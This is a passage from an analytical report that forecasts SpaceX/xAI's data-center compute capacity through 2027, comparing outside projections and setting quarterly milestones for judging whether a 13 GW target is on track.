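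Epoch AI's projections are lower still, but they don't cover the whole company's plans. On 6 November it projected 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027. Adding Colossus I brings the total to about 1.9 GW, less than SpaceX says it already has. Epoch AI includes a planned data center only after construction has started and completion looks likely, so its database leaves out most of what SpaceX would have to build in 2027.

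Musk's record on dates is the doubters' best argument. In 2011 he said the Falcon Heavy rocket would fly in 2013, but it first flew in 2018. In 2019 he promised over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020, but Tesla's first paid rides began in 2025. Both projects needed new technology, while a data center uses equipment that other companies already make, so the January claim about Colossus 2 is a fairer comparison for the 2027 target. If SpaceX added 10 GW a year but ran four to eight months late, it would end 2027 with about 6.3 to 9.7 GW instead of 13 GW.

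| Source | Date | Total at the end of 2027 | Relation to the October target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, via NextBigFuture | July 2026 | 4 to 5 GW, implied by 8 GW in 2028 | earlier |
| Musk | 4 August | closer to 10 GW than 5 | earlier |
| Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues | 7 August | about 10 GW | earlier |
| Patra and Kapadia | 14 August | about 10 GW of chips, if 15 GW of power is running | earlier |
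| Musk | 20 October | 13 GW | the target itself |
| Knuhtsen and colleagues | 3 November | 13 GW "possible", over 9 GW identified | later |

SpaceX seems most likely to reach between 7 and 10 GW. The low end is roughly what SpaceX had running and under construction in November plus half of the identified sites. The high end requires all of those sites and some that SemiAnalysis had not yet found.

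### What to check in each quarter of 2027

The table assumes that SpaceX starts 2027 with 3 GW. To be on course, it would have to add at least 1.3 GW in the first quarter, the most it could add in the last quarter of 2026 under Musk's forecast, and then 2.9 GW in each of the other three quarters. The off-course limit for March is the total SpaceX would have if it added only 0.8 GW, the least that 200,000 GB300s a month should provide. Below the limits for June and September, SpaceX would need to add more than 3.8 GW in each remaining quarter, which is twice what 200,000 Vera Rubins a month would add.

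| End of | On course for 13 GW | Off course | Power needed for the on-course total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 3.0 GW | under 2.5 GW | 3.8 to 4.5 GW |
| March 2027 | 4.3 GW | under 3.8 GW | 5.4 to 6.5 GW |
| June 2027 | 7.2 GW | under 5.4 GW | 9.1 to 10.9 GW |
| September 2027 | 10.1 GW | under 9.2 GW | 12.7 to 15.3 GW |
| December 2027 | 13.0 GW | under 13.0 GW | 16.4 to 19.7 GW |

The power column uses the light and middle assumptions from the first section. SpaceX published its third-quarter results 20 days after the quarter ended, so the compute totals should appear about three to five weeks after each date. Other evidence will often come sooner:

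- December 2026: Officials vote on the Arizona campus and on a tax break at Starbase on 9 December. The Starbase vote will reveal little, because two of the three commissioners work for SpaceX, as Giella (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX data centers face key votes on same day*, points out. Images should show by the end of the month whether Gun Range and Spam have their cooling equipment.
- January to March: SpaceX should have at least 4.8 GW under construction by the end of March if buildings take five months. A large part of it should be outside the Memphis area. If images still show only 3 or 4 GW, SpaceX would have to build faster than it ever has.
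- April to June: The cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubins should be running by the end of June and should add about 1.4 GW. Solaris should report over 1.1 GW in operation for xAI. Permit files and grid agreements should by then account for most of the 16 to 20 GW of power needed at the end of the year.
- July to September: The temporary turbines at Southaven have to be gone by the end of July, and their removal should not reduce the computing there. A building that starts after August will probably miss the end of the year even if it takes only four months. By the end of September, the last 2.9 GW of halls should have roofs, with coolers and a power supply going in beside them.
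- October to December: SpaceX would have to install about 300,000 Vera Rubins a month to add the last 2.9 GW. A total above 7.5 GW at the end of December would still meet the August target. If SpaceX reports 13 GW in early 2028 but outsiders can find only 10 GW of power, no more than about 8 GW of the chips can be running at full load.
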